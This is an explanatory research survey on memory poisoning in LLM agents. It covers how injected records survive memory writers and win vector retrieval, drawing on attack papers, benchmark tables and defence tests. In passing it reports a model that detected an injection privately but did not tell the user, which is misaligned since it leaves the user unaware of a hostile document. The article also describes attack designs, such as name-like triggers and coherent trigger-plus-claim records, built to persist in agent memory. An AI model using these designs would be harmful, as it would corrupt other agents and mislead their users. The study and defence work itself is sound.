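# Why injected records persist in the memory of LLM agents: retrievability and stealth in vector stores

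## How agent memory works and what an injected record must survive

A large language model (LLM) agent is a program in which a language model chooses the actions. It receives a request, picks a step, often carries it out with a tool such as a mailbox or a database, and uses the result to pick the next step. Many agents also keep records between sessions in a memory store, which they search before or during each new task.

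Because old records shape new tasks, an attacker who gets a single false record into the store can influence sessions long afterward. Security researchers call this memory poisoning. An injected record is a stored entry whose content an attacker caused, whether or not the attacker chose the wording. A genuine record comes from ordinary use. Many injected records have no effect because the memory software may drop them, later searches may not return them, or the model may see them and act no differently.

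### Why agents keep records

A language model works only from its context window, the limited stretch of text it can process at once. When a session ends or a conversation outgrows the window, the model loses access to the earlier text. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) describes a debugging assistant that spends a week on one codebase. Without memory, it has to relearn the directory layout every Monday, and it retries the fix that crashed the build on Friday.

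Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mem0* that larger context windows only delay the problem, because weeks of conversation eventually exceed any window. Conversations also change topic. A user may mention being vegetarian, talk about programming for hours and then ask about dinner, with thousands of words of code between the question and the one useful sentence. Du cites MemoryArena, a benchmark of linked tasks spread over several sessions, where replacing an active memory with a long context alone cut task completion from over 80% to roughly 45%.

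The working cycle is simple in outline. Before a session the agent searches the store and puts whatever comes back into the context window, next to the new request. The model then does the task with those records in view. Afterwards a component called the memory writer, usually a language model itself, selects, shortens and rewrites what to keep. (Some systems also write during the session.) Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, a benchmark for poisoning attacks, put this as two operations:

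c_t = ρ(M_{t−1}, x_t)  and  M_t = U(M_{t−1}, τ_t)

Here x_t is the request in session t, M is the store, c_t is the retrieved text and τ_t is the full transcript of the session. ρ is the search, and U is everything the system does when it writes to the store. The transcript includes every web page, email and tool result the agent read, and the next write can draw on all of it. The retrieved text also affects the agent's actions, which become part of the transcript. Du says this loop is why one bad write can pollute a store for many steps.

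### Searching by similarity

Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Memory in the LLM Era*, classify twelve memory systems, and eleven of them search by vector, alone or alongside other methods. In a vector search, a neural network called an encoder turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers placed so that texts of similar meaning lie close together. The query goes through the same encoder. The system then compares the query's vector q with each record's vector r, most often by cosine similarity:

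cos(q, r) = (q · r) / (|q| |r|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and negative when the angle is wider. Top-k retrieval returns the k records with the highest scores. *A-MEM* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) uses this procedure, usually with k = 10.

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough for an example. A user asks what to cook tonight, and the request has the embedding (0.8, 0.6). The store holds three genuine records, which say that the user is vegetarian (0.6, 0.8), that the user likes quick recipes (1, 0), and that a software test fails on Windows (−0.6, 0.8). Each vector has length 1, so the cosine equals the dot product q · r, and the scores are 0.96, 0.80 and 0. With k = 2, the model receives the two records about food. If a false record praising one brand of stock cubes is added at (0.96, 0.28), it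 scores 0.94 and replaces the record about quick recipes in second place. It is retrieved because it outscores the record in kth place, and the score does not depend on whether a record is true or who caused it.

The text that the search compares can differ from the text that changes the agent's behaviour. *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) and *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) both describe attacks on agents whose records pair a past request with the way the agent handled it. The search compares the new request only with the past requests, but it returns the whole record, and the model treats the recorded handling as an example to follow.

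### Forms of memory

What the writer does to incoming text, and what the search gives back, depends on the form of the store.

Mem0, built by Chhikara and colleagues, uses a language model to extract short factual statements from each exchange and stores them as records. For each statement, the system retrieves the ten most similar existing records, and the model chooses whether to add the statement, update an old record, delete a record the statement contradicts, or do nothing. The model can therefore discard an incoming statement at this step, but the statement can also lead it to delete a genuine record.

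A-MEM stores memories as linked notes, each containing the original content and the keywords, tags and description that a language model generated for it. All of these go into the note's embedding. When a new note arrives, the model may rewrite the descriptions and tags of its nearest neighbours, so injected content can change records that the attacker did not edit directly.

Graph stores break text into entities and relationships. Zep's *Context Graph overview* gives the example "Kendra loves Adidas shoes", where Kendra and the shoes are the entities and "loves" links them. Graphiti, the open-source framework Zep is built on, also keeps the source passages, which it calls episodes. This separation can affect whether a search returns injected text. In one banking run that Yang and colleagues inspected, the episode held the injected text word for word, but the search returned relationship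 facts that omitted it.

The fourth form of memory doesn't use search. *MemGPT* (2023) divided memory into text inside the context window and text outside it, much as a computer divides data between working memory and disk. Its successor, Letta, keeps core blocks permanently in the prompt. Letta's *Memory blocks (core memory)* describes them as "always visible - no retrieval needed", and several agents can share one block. A false statement in a core block doesn't have to resemble a query to reach the model, but an attacker still has to get it into the block and keep it there.

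### Three routes into the store

The most powerful attacker can write to the store directly, choosing the exact wording of a record and bypassing the memory writer. Chen and colleagues assume partial access of this kind, enough to add a few entries. They justify the assumption by pointing to agents that use a third-party retrieval service or an unverified knowledge base.

Dong and colleagues drop that assumption. Their attacker is an ordinary user of an agent whose memory serves all its users, and can only ask questions and read the answers. The questions lead the agent to produce misleading records itself. In their medical example, later requests about one patient then bring up another patient's prescription. User feedback after each task helps determine whether the agent stores the record, and during the injection the attacker gives that feedback. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that if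 each user had a separate memory, the attacker would need something like a hijacked account.

The third route is outside content that the agent reads while working, such as a web page, document, email or tool result. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, study only this route and exclude direct access and shared stores because they require stronger assumptions. Their attacker cannot read the store, see the agent's reasoning or pose as the user. Yang and colleagues work under similar limits. They attach one injected text to one tool result in one session, then run ordinary tasks without interfering further. Their example is an email that misstates where a user wants invoices forwarded. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but if the memory writer stores the false preference, every later invoice is at risk.

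Injection through outside content requires the least from the attacker, but it is also the hardest route for a record to survive. The text must get through a rewriting step the attacker does not control, then compete for retrieval with entries the attacker has never seen.

### How memory poisoning differs from its relatives

In prompt injection, a model follows instructions that an attacker has hidden in its input. According to Dash and colleagues, a prompt injection works only while the attacker's text is in the context window, whereas memory poisoning needs one successful write to memory. In *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026), David Kasabji of the security firm Conscia says that the effect of prompt injection "typically disappears" when the conversation ends, while a planted memory may come back weeks later.

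Yang and colleagues measured both effects with the same texts. With plain injected texts, the agent followed the attacker's aim more often in the session where it first read them (21% to 25%, depending on the memory system) than in later tasks (8% to 21%). After they used an automated search to tune the texts to each system, the texts worked more often in later tasks on all five systems. On A-MEM, the tuned text worked in 19% of first sessions and 44% of later tasks. A test that stops at the end of the first session would badly underrate such a text. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) points out that defences have a similar problem, because a detector that examines one turn at a time cannot observe both the planting and the later use.

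Poisoning a static document collection is more similar to memory injection. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a model answers with the help of passages from a fixed body of documents, and an attacker may slip in a false one. The search can be identical to a memory search, but what happens to the false text differs. A document stays as its author wrote it, and the documents it competes with change only when someone edits the collection. In agent memory, the writer may reword an injected record before storing it, each session adds competing records, and the agent may write the injected content again after acting on it, which is called propagation. Findings from static collections therefore apply to retrieval but provide little evidence about writing or survival. Chen and colleagues could use one method against both kinds of store because direct access bypasses the memory writer.

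### Attempts outside the laboratory

Companies already try to plant records of this kind. Microsoft (2026) described the practice in *Manipulating AI memory for profit*, a post on its security blog dated 10 February, and named it AI Recommendation Poisoning. A website offers a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's own assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request for a summary and an instruction to treat the company as a trusted source in future.

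Over 60 days of reviewing links in email traffic, Microsoft's researchers found 50 distinct prompts of this type (the post's summary says "over 50") from 31 companies in 14 industries. All the senders were real businesses, including health and finance sites and one security vendor, and free software for building the buttons was available. This route does not fit neatly among the three above because the text comes from outside but reaches the assistant as the user's own message, which Dash and colleagues explicitly rule out for their attacker.

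These are counts of attempts. Microsoft does not report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the statement or how long any saved statement lasted. It says that effectiveness and persistence varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. The post shows a saved memory, but only in a demonstration with a fictional website. The sample leaves out instructions hidden in documents and web pages, so it cannot measure how common memory poisoning is overall.

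### Written, retrieved and used

For any of those 50 prompts to matter, the assistant had to save the statement, bring it back in a later conversation and answer differently because of it. The same chain holds for every attack on a memory store, with the qualification that a core block makes retrieval automatic. For a given later session:

P(attack works) = P(written) × P(retrieved, if written) × P(used, if retrieved)

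Each stage has its own measure. The write success rate is the share of attempts that leave the attacker's meaning in the store. The retrieval success rate is the share of later queries or sessions in which the agent retrieves an injected record. The use rate is the share of cases in which the agent's behaviour follows the attacker's aim. A conditional use rate counts only cases where retrieval succeeded, while an end-to-end rate counts all cases.

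Yang and colleagues report all of these for five systems. The figures below are for plain, untuned texts. The agent's model was GPT-5.6-Luna, and the later tasks came from the same field. Memora, the one system not yet described, links extracted facts to the episodes they came from.

| Memory system | Written (% of runs) | Retrieved (% of later sessions) | Used, if retrieved (%) | Used, end to end (% of later sessions) |
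|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9 | 89.8 | 23.4 | 21.0 |
| Memora | 97.9 | 86.2 | 23.7 | 20.4 |
| Letta | 98.9 | 64.9 | 23.6 | 15.3 |
| Mem0 | 60.8 | 56.7 | 13.9 | 7.9 |
| Graphiti | 98.4 | 33.4 | 23.2 | 7.8 |

Four of the systems stored the injected text almost every time, but their end-to-end rates range from 8% to 21%, so storage rates alone don't show how exposed a system is. Graphiti and Mem0 have the same end-to-end rate for different reasons. Graphiti nearly always stored the text but usually failed to return it, while Mem0 lost much of it at the write stage. The retrieval column already counts runs where nothing was written as failures, so the last column is the product of the two before it. The write figures are also generous, since the language model that judged them accepted fragments of the attacker's meaning as a success.

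A high conditional use rate can also be misleading. Yang and colleagues filled the stores with about 50 sessions of harmless conversation before a tuned attack on tasks from several fields. Graphiti had the highest conditional use rate of the five, at 29%, but it returned an injected record in only 5% of later sessions, so its end-to-end rate was 1.5%.

Success rates also drop between stages in the older studies. Dong and colleagues got their records into memory 98.2% of the time and produced the behaviour they wanted 76.8% of the time. Chen and colleagues report 82% success at retrieval and 63% end to end, both on queries containing a phrase the attacker chose. But their abstract gives an average "attack success rate" above 80%, and Lin and colleagues repeat that figure in their survey.

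Papers define "attack success" differently. Dash and colleagues count an attack as successful if it leaves the attacker's instruction, or a paraphrase of it, in the store, so their average of 50.46% is the rate at which instructions are written to memory. Yang and colleagues measure success in the session in which the agent first reads the injected text, before memory plays any part.

Which system looks more vulnerable also depends on the unit of counting. In the table above, the attack succeeded in 15.3% of later tasks on Letta and 7.8% on Graphiti. But it succeeded at least once in 24.7% of runs on Graphiti and 16.7% on Letta, because the successes on Letta were concentrated in fewer runs.

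## Getting past the memory writer

The memory writer usually reduces a session transcript, which can run to thousands of words, to a few sentences. Suppose a user thanks the agent for a report, complains about the weather, and mentions that the Lisbon office now closes at four and that her manager is away until June. A typical writer drops the thanks and the weather and saves two short records in its own words, one about the office and one about the manager. This helps the user because short records on a single topic are easier to match to later questions. An attacker's text goes through the same process and may no longer work as intended once stored.

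### What sets off a write

Dash and colleagues distinguish four channels through which agents write to memory. An agent may store something because it was explicitly told to. It may follow a standing policy in its system prompt (the developer's fixed instructions to the model) to save anything relevant or important. It may summarise the history when the context window fills up or the session ends, which is called compaction. Or it may turn a finished task into a reusable procedure, or skill, which it loads when a similar task comes up.

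An explicit instruction to remember something determines what the record will say, while in the other channels the model judges what to keep. Explicit instructions are dangerous because a model reads everything as one stream of text, so it can mistake an instruction on a web page for a request from the user. The model's judgement fails because a policy to save relevant information rarely specifies whose information, and because a summary made during compaction can mix what the user said with text from a stranger's document.

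How hard it is to get past the memory writer depends on how much of the injected text has to survive. Sometimes only the content has to survive, in any wording, and *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) counts successful writes on that basis. By that standard, many writers let nearly everything through. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) sent emails with hidden false information to five kinds of agent and got it into memory in about 98% of attempts. They attribute this to agents retaining almost every interaction.

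Some attacks rely on a trigger, a word or phrase that causes the injected record to be retrieved when it appears in a later query. These attacks work only if the memory writer keeps the trigger and the false statement in the same record, and the trigger's wording still matches the query.

### How rewriting breaks an attack

In *MemPoison*, Wang, Chen and Yang (2026) tested attacks of this kind on memory writers that select and rewrite, and found that the attacks fail in three ways.

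The memory writer may drop the trigger as unimportant. Attacks designed for static document collections often place a trigger next to an unrelated false statement, and a model selecting facts to keep treats the odd phrase as noise. The false statement may still be stored, but without the trigger it has no link to the queries the attacker targeted.

If the writer keeps both parts, it may store them separately, as it did with the office and the manager. A query containing the trigger then retrieves the record with the trigger, while the false statement is in another record.

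The memory writer may also reword the record. A paraphrase that preserves the meaning for a human reader can still move the record's embedding away from the queries it was supposed to match. Text that an attacker has tuned closely for retrieval can therefore become harder to retrieve after the writer rewords it.

To measure the damage, Wang and colleagues built a personal assistant, a medical agent and a financial agent, and gave each one 2,000 genuine records. They injected one record through a single conversation turn, then asked 100 test questions containing the trigger. They ran each agent on A-MEM, Mem0 and LangMem, the memory component of the LangChain toolkit. For comparison, they also ran each one on a plain store that keeps text word for word. They counted a write as successful only if both the trigger and the false statement were in memory afterwards.

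Chen and colleagues' method, adapted to work through conversation, succeeded end to end on 43% to 72% of triggered questions with the plain store, but on at most 2% with Mem0. Both parts reached Mem0's memory in 57% of attempts on the personal assistant, 7% on the medical agent and 1% on the financial one. Dong and colleagues' method depends on a chain of reasoning steps, which the memory writers cut short or scattered over several records. It succeeded on 3% to 14% of questions with Mem0.

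These rates are low because the writers damage the trigger, which is meant to make the record retrievable, not because they detect false content. When Wang and colleagues injected the false statement without a trigger as a control, the three systems stored it in 87% to 100% of attempts.

### What survives rewriting

Wang and colleagues then designed an attack around what memory writers tend to preserve. The trigger and the false claim form one coherent statement in which each part depends on the other, so a writer that splits text into separate facts is more likely to keep them together. The trigger also resembles a name. A model can replace most words in a sentence with synonyms, but replacing a name changes what the sentence is about, so models tend to copy names word for word. The trigger also affects the search, because texts containing it have embeddings close to one another and away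 from those of the genuine records.

Removing one property at a time shows where each one matters. The figures below are for Mem0, and each range covers the three agents.

| Version of the attack | Both parts written (%) | Injected record ranked first (%) | Used, end to end (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four properties | 94–98 | 94–98 | 91–95 |
| Trigger and statement merely placed side by side | 49–58 | 0 | 0 |
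| Trigger does not resemble a name | 82–92 | 40–72 | 36–68 |
| Embeddings of triggered texts not close together | 93–97 | 24–56 | 21–54 |
| Embeddings not kept away from genuine records | 92–98 | 33–78 | 32–75 |

Without the coherent statement, both parts still reached the store in about half the attempts, but the search never ranked the injected record first. Wang and colleagues attribute this to splitting.

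Making the trigger resemble a name has a large effect on retrieval and a smaller one on the write rate. When the trigger did not resemble a name, the writer often treated it as a string of loosely connected words and rewrote it in better English, for instance by adding a conjunction. Longer triggers also did worse, because the writer paraphrased or compressed them more often. The two embedding properties hardly affect the write rate.

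Across all nine pairings of agent and memory system, the success rate ranged from 0.77 to 0.95, with the highest for the personal assistant on Mem0. These rates cover only questions that contain the trigger, so they don't show how often an ordinary user would set off the attack. The attacker also took part in the conversation, which is the text these memory writers are designed to learn from, so a sentence buried in a web page might succeed less often.

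Rewriting breaks many attacks, but adding more of it does not stop them all. Wang and colleagues had a second model paraphrase every record before storage and every query before the search. This cut the success rate of Chen and colleagues' method to zero, but Wang and colleagues' own attack still succeeded on 77% to 89% of questions, depending on the paraphrasing model. Paraphrasers preserve names for the same reason that memory writers do.

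They also tried discarding records with high perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. The strictest threshold cut their attack to 40%. It also threw out genuine records, and the agent's accuracy on ordinary questions was 71%, compared with 86% at the loosest threshold.

### Who does the writing

In most of these tests, the model that answered questions did not write the memory. Wang and colleagues also attacked Hermes Agent, an open-source agent in which one model does both. They presented a harmful medical recommendation as the user's preference. With four of the seven models they tried, including GPT-4o, the agent stored it every time. With Claude Opus 4.6, the agent stored it in 20% of cases and followed it in 12%. When Claude Opus 4.6 only answered questions and another component wrote the memory, the figures were 92% and 88%. Wang and colleagues infer that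 safety training may help more when a model selects what to store than when it answers from existing records. The two set-ups also differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues varied the writer more systematically in *Hidden in Memory* (2026). Their attacker controls only a document that the user shares with an assistant, and wants the assistant to save a false statement about the user. They built 700 test cases from material such as news articles, court rulings and code. In 500, the false statement concerns behaviour, meaning the user's preferences, beliefs or circumstances. The other 200 concern agent actions, such as where the user supposedly wants exported files sent. An automated search on other models produced one reusable text, which they applied to every document and goal.

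In one arrangement, the assistant saved memories itself by calling a memory tool. In the other, a separate model, the external manager, reviewed the exchange afterwards and chose what to save, using a prompt adapted from Mem0. Another language model judged whether the saved text carried the attacker's meaning. The table gives the write success rates.

| Model | Behaviour, memory tool (%) | Behaviour, external manager (%) | Agent action, memory tool (%) | Agent action, external manager (%) |
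|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 75.0 | 91.5 | 46.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 80.4 | 97.0 | 61.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2 | 86.4 | 88.5 | 82.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0 | 78.8 | 81.0 | 65.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 | 54.2 | 67.0 | 59.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 | 13.6 | 6.5 | 5.5 |

With a memory tool, agent-action goals were harder to plant than behaviour goals on every model, and for Sonnet the rate fell from 64.2% to 6.5%. Goals involving data leaks or brute-force attacks were among the hardest. Pulipaka and colleagues suggest that safety training makes models react more to openly harmful instructions than to statements that look like ordinary preferences, such as a false claim that someone prefers one brand of vacuum cleaner.

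External managers lowered the rate in every pairing, although Sonnet's one-point difference on agent actions is within the margin of error. This seems to conflict with the result for Claude Opus, which did better when it wrote its own memories. The results probably differ because the writers received different inputs. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, the separate writer processed the attacker's message. In the tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, the manager received only the user's question and the assistant's reply, not the document, so the attack worked only if the assistant included the false statement in its reply and the manager then judged it worth saving.

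The write rate also depends heavily on the choice of manager. Pulipaka and colleagues replayed 70 cases for each of the six assistants through five inexpensive manager models. Averaged over the assistants, the write rate was 24.3% with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 63.8% with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The external-manager columns in the table above use Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, so they show results for the most permissive of the five. The cautious managers often wrote nothing in borderline cases, or recorded the document's topic but missed the false preference.

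In tests by Pulipaka and colleagues with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite as manager, the rate ranged from 15.7% with Sonnet as the assistant to 82.9% with DeepSeek. Their conclusion that the manager matters more than the assistant is more general than their figures support.

Sonnet also behaved differently from the other models when nothing entered memory through the tool. In those cases, it openly refused 41.9% of the time on behaviour goals and 61.2% on agent actions, often telling the user that the document contained an embedded instruction. The other models mostly answered the user's question without mentioning the instruction. Under one of the defences, GPT-5.5 identified the injection in its private reasoning but still gave a normal-looking reply. The attack failed, but the user did not learn that the document was hostile.

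The write rates depend on the set-up as well as the model. Working partly from leaked prompts, Pulipaka and colleagues tried to reproduce each company's set-up, including how it presents documents and what its system prompt says about memory. GPT-5.5's write rate dropped when they ran it in set-ups modelled on Claude's and Gemini's.

In manual tests on public chat sites, the attack also planted the memory in 24 of 25 cases on ChatGPT and 24 of 25 on Claude. The cases were selected from attacks that had already worked, so the results confirm that the attack works on deployed products but cannot serve as overall success rates.

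### How freely an agent saves

Dash and colleagues compared two agents that run the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, under different write policies. Hermes Agent saves information often and compacts its memory once it passes 2,200 characters. OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, is more conservative about writing to memory. The attacker's instruction reached memory in 66.67% of cases on Hermes and 34.25% on OpenClaw, averaged over the attack classes that applied to each. The Hermes average includes attacks on skills, which OpenClaw doesn't create. Over the five classes that both agents faced, it is slightly higher, at about 68%.

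The gap between Hermes and OpenClaw is widest for text that contains no instruction. A plausible false fact, written like any other line in a policy document, entered memory 64.50% of the time on Hermes and 8.33% on OpenClaw. Repeating a false claim so that compaction would treat it as important worked 85.17% of the time on Hermes and 45.10% on OpenClaw. The gap was smallest for instructions that took effect only after the user gave an ordinary reply, such as agreement, at 76.00% on Hermes and 67.89% on OpenClaw. A cautious retention policy offers little protection against these instructions, presumably because the user appears to have approved the write.

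Hermes was also more vulnerable once an instruction was in memory. It places its saved memory in the prompt at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw searches memory only when the model calls a search tool. Of the instructions that reached memory, 64.70% affected a later session on Hermes, compared with 17.40% on OpenClaw.

Dash and colleagues conclude that agents which write and retrieve more freely are easier to poison. Their comparison fits that conclusion but cannot isolate the effect of the write and retrieval policy, because the two agents also differ in their prompts and architecture. Some test cases, including those for email and web browsing, gave the model the text labeled as untrusted instead of letting the agent fetch it. The model also matters. When running on Claude Opus 4.6, Hermes stored only 20% of the statements that Wang and colleagues injected.

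The memory tools that Pulipaka and colleagues tested saved content mainly when asked to. In a test of 20 phrasings on 30 cases each, direct requests to save something worked at least 90% of the time on GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6, while brief notes and indirect remarks worked at most 13.3% of the time. An attack on such a system therefore has to contain something that looks like a request, which a defence can try to detect. An attack on a system with a policy like that of Hermes does not need to contain one.

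### Defending the write

Pulipaka and colleagues tested several defences that act before anything enters memory. The simplest adds instructions to the system prompt telling the model not to save anything based only on outside content. They also automatically refined those instructions by trial and error, checking each version against both attacks and legitimate requests to save. Another defence, called spotlighting, puts markers around each document and adds a reminder that its contents are untrusted.

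They then reran the attack search with the defences on, so that the attacker's text could adapt to them. The rates below are for behaviour goals with a memory tool.

| Model | No defence (%) | Simple instructions (%) | Optimised instructions (%) | Optimised instructions, adapted attack (%) | Simple instructions plus markers, adapted attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 94.6 | 1.2 | 15.2 | 2.6 |
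| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 96.8 | 0.0 | 2.6 | 26.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2 | 89.4 | 0.4 | 25.2 | 56.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0 | 86.6 | 6.2 | 64.6 | 3.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 | 21.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The same few lines of simple instructions stopped every attack on Gemini but almost none on GPT-5.4. Optimised instructions brought the attack success rate below 7% on all six models, but the adapted attack raised it back to 64.6% on Kimi and 25.2% on DeepSeek. Adding markers protected Kimi but not DeepSeek. A developer would have to test each defence on the model in use, and again after changing the model.

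The adapted figures are not an upper limit either, and a more persistent attacker might do better. They come from one automated search, which sometimes produced a weaker text than the original. On GPT-5.4 with simple instructions, the adapted version planted 56.0% of agent-action goals, compared with 83.5% for the original.

The instructions did not stop models from saving what users asked them to save. Pulipaka and colleagues made 70 direct requests to each model under both the simple and the optimised versions, and the models called the memory tool in 839 of the 840 runs. The optimised instructions allow a write only when the user's own typed message asks for one, so an assistant that follows them can no longer save useful facts from what it reads unless the user tells it to. The test did not measure this drawback because none of the requests involved a document.

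Scanning the document first avoids relying on the assistant's judgement. Pulipaka and colleagues asked a separate model to flag any injected instruction in a document and mark where it began and ended, so that software could cut it out. The best scanner, Gemma-4-26B, located at least 95% of the injected instructions and raised no false alarms on clean documents. The test used 20 fixed templates with recognisable instructions.

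Dash and colleagues tested existing prompt-injection detectors on a wider range of attacks. PromptArmor, the best of the four, caught 84.44% of attacks with explicit signs of manipulation and 42.50% of those without. Adapting it to memory poisoning did not help. A false network policy written in the style of a real one contains no suspicious wording for a detector to find.

For attacks of that kind, Dash and colleagues recommend narrower rules about what an agent may store, and a record of where each entry came from, so that the software can treat a stranger's document differently from the user's own words. They did not test either proposal. Torres and colleagues built a saving policy with three levels of strictness and combined it with a screen at retrieval. They report a large drop in attack success with little loss of usefulness. Labels showing where an entry came from could be lost when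 the memory writer compacts entries, since it can merge a user's remark and a line from a web page into a single sentence.

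## Retrieval scores and competition from genuine records

A search returns only k records, so an injected record must displace a genuine one to be retrieved. Whether it can do so depends on the other records as much as on its own wording.

### The condition for retrieval

Take a store with one injected record and any number of genuine ones. For a query q, let s(q) be the injected record's score, and let g_k(q) be the kth highest score among the genuine records. Ties aside, the search returns the injected record exactly when

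s(q) > g_k(q)

The injected record is retrieved for query q only if its score exceeds g_k(q), the k-th highest score among the genuine records. In that case at most k − 1 genuine records score higher, which leaves it a place in the top k. Otherwise, genuine records fill all k places.

Both sides of the inequality change with the query, and the cut-off also changes with the store. The same false sentence can therefore reach the model for one user but never for another who has told the agent more about the subject. In the earlier cooking example, one more genuine record about food, scoring 0.95, would have kept out the false record about stock cubes, which scored 0.94.

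An attacker may need to fill more than one of the k retrieved places, because one bad example among four good ones may not affect the model's output. Injected records fill at least j places when the jth-best injected record scores higher than the genuine record ranked k − j + 1. With k = 5, filling one place requires one injected record that scores higher than the fifth-best genuine record, while filling three requires three that all score higher than the third-best.

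### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that genuine records' scores against a query follow a normal distribution with mean 0.30 and standard deviation 0.10, and that k is 5. Define the cut-off c as the score that five genuine records should exceed on average. For a store of N records,

N × [1 − Φ((c − 0.30) / 0.10)] = 5

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies less than z standard deviations above the mean. With 1,000 records, five records are the top 0.5%. That share begins 2.58 standard deviations above the mean, so the cut-off is 0.30 + 0.258, or about 0.56.

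| Genuine records in the store | Cut-off | Does a record scoring 0.57 exceed it? |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.46 | Yes |
| 1,000 | 0.56 | Yes, narrowly |
| 3,000 | 0.59 | No |
| 100, plus 20 on the query's topic | 0.63 | No |

The 20 extra records in the last row are on the same topic as the query, so their scores have a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.05. They raise the cut-off further than 2,900 unrelated records do. If all the records were unrelated, the store would need more than 10,000 of them for the cut-off to reach 0.63.

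The score needed to reach the top five rises slowly as unrelated records are added to the store, because each has only a small chance of ranking that high. Adding records on the query's topic raises it more, because nearly every one is a serious competitor.

These cut-offs are averages, and the fifth-highest score varies by query. If each query gave the genuine records new, independent scores, an injected record scoring 0.57 would reach the top five almost always with 100 genuine records, about 73% of the time with 1,000 and about 2% with 3,000. In practice the injected record's own score also varies with the query, which makes the decline more gradual.

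Raising k lowers the cut-off, but by less with each step. With 1,000 records in the example, the cut-off is 0.61 for k = 1, 0.56 for k = 5 and 0.54 for k = 9.

### Larger stores and larger k

*Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents*, by Chuanchao Zang and colleagues, tests both effects with an attack called PipePoison. The attacker works only through outside content and knows the topic of the later question but not its wording. To tune the text, the attacker runs local copies of agents with a separate store of made-up competing records.

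Zang and colleagues tested 12 set-ups, pairing each of three agent frameworks with each of four memory systems, on 300 tasks from three public memory benchmarks. Each store held 1,000 genuine records, including the correct answers to the test questions, and retrieval used k = 5. In one task, the attacker wants the agent to believe that a family celebration has a budget of $2,200, but this false figure has to compete with the true one in the store.

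The retrieval success rate here is the share of cases in which the top k retrieved records include any derived from the attacker's text, even if the memory writer has removed the harmful part. The use rate is measured end to end.

They then varied the store size and k in four settings. In one, the attacker had tuned the text on a copy of the set-up under attack. In the other three, the target differed from the set-ups the attacker had used in its memory system and agent framework, in its language model and encoder, or in all four.

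Growing the store from 100 to 3,000 genuine records reduced retrieval in every setting. Retrieval fell most when the language model and encoder formed an unfamiliar pair, from 99% with 100 records to 86% with 1,000 and 77% with 3,000. Write rates stayed stable, as expected, because competing records affect only the search.

Tripling the store from 1,000 to 3,000 records weakened the attack only a little, with end-to-end use falling from 67–73% to 59–69%. This fits the slow rise of the cut-off in the invented example if most of the added records were about other subjects. Zang and colleagues do not report how many of the added records shared a topic with the test question, so the sweep cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of topic.

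Raising k, the number of records retrieved per query, had a larger effect. With 1,000 genuine records, end-to-end use rose from 34–39% at k = 1 to 67–73% at k = 5, then rose little further up to k = 9. Even an agent that retrieves only one record per query would have followed the attacker in about a third of cases. In those cases, the false record outranked every genuine record, including the one with the correct answer.

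Some attacks use several records that do harm only when they are in the context window together. *MemPoison: Uncovering Persistent Memory Threats and Structural Blind Spots in LLM Agents* (2026), a different paper from the *MemPoison* of Wang and colleagues, varied k for such attacks while holding everything else fixed. The attacks' success began to climb most steeply at about k = 2, the smallest value at which two records can appear together.

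The size of the store has little effect on the retrieval of a record that scores far above every genuine record. When Wang and colleagues increased the number of genuine records from 1,000 to 7,000, a single injected record tied to a trigger still ranked first for more than 95% of queries containing that trigger. Texts containing the trigger lie apart from genuine records in the embedding space, so new genuine records don't compete with the injected one for these queries.

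### Genuine records about the same subject

MINJA, the attack by Dong and colleagues, targets every later request that contains a chosen term, such as a patient's number, a drug or a product. It has no tuned trigger. Since the search compares only requests, the attacker needs stored requests that resemble the ones other users will type.

The attacker starts with an ordinary question about the chosen term and adds misleading text. The attacker then shortens that text in later versions, until the agent stores the plain question alongside the misleading reasoning. The plain version is the easiest to retrieve, because any leftover text makes the stored question less similar to what a normal user would write.

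This procedure also leaves many records behind. For each chosen term on the medical agent, Dong and colleagues used 15 questions in five or six versions each, and nearly every version succeeded, adding about 75 to 90 injected records to the store. The same store started with four genuine records and gained 50 more from ordinary requests during the test.

None of those 50 requests contained the chosen term. The attacker had therefore written nearly everything in the store about the patient or drug that later questions concerned. This corresponds to the invented example before anyone adds the 20 records on the topic. The average success rate of 76.8% was measured against competition from genuine records about other patients, drugs and products.

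Dong and colleagues varied the number of genuine requests, using three pairs of terms for each dataset. MIMIC-III and eICU are collections of hospital records, and Webshop is a simulated online shop. The table shows end-to-end use rates.

| Dataset | 25 genuine requests (%) | 50 (%) | 75 (%) | 100 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | 68.9 | 61.1 | 44.4 | 31.1 |
| eICU | 95.6 | 87.8 | 82.2 | 88.9 |
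| Webshop | 98.9 | 97.8 | 96.7 | 97.8 |

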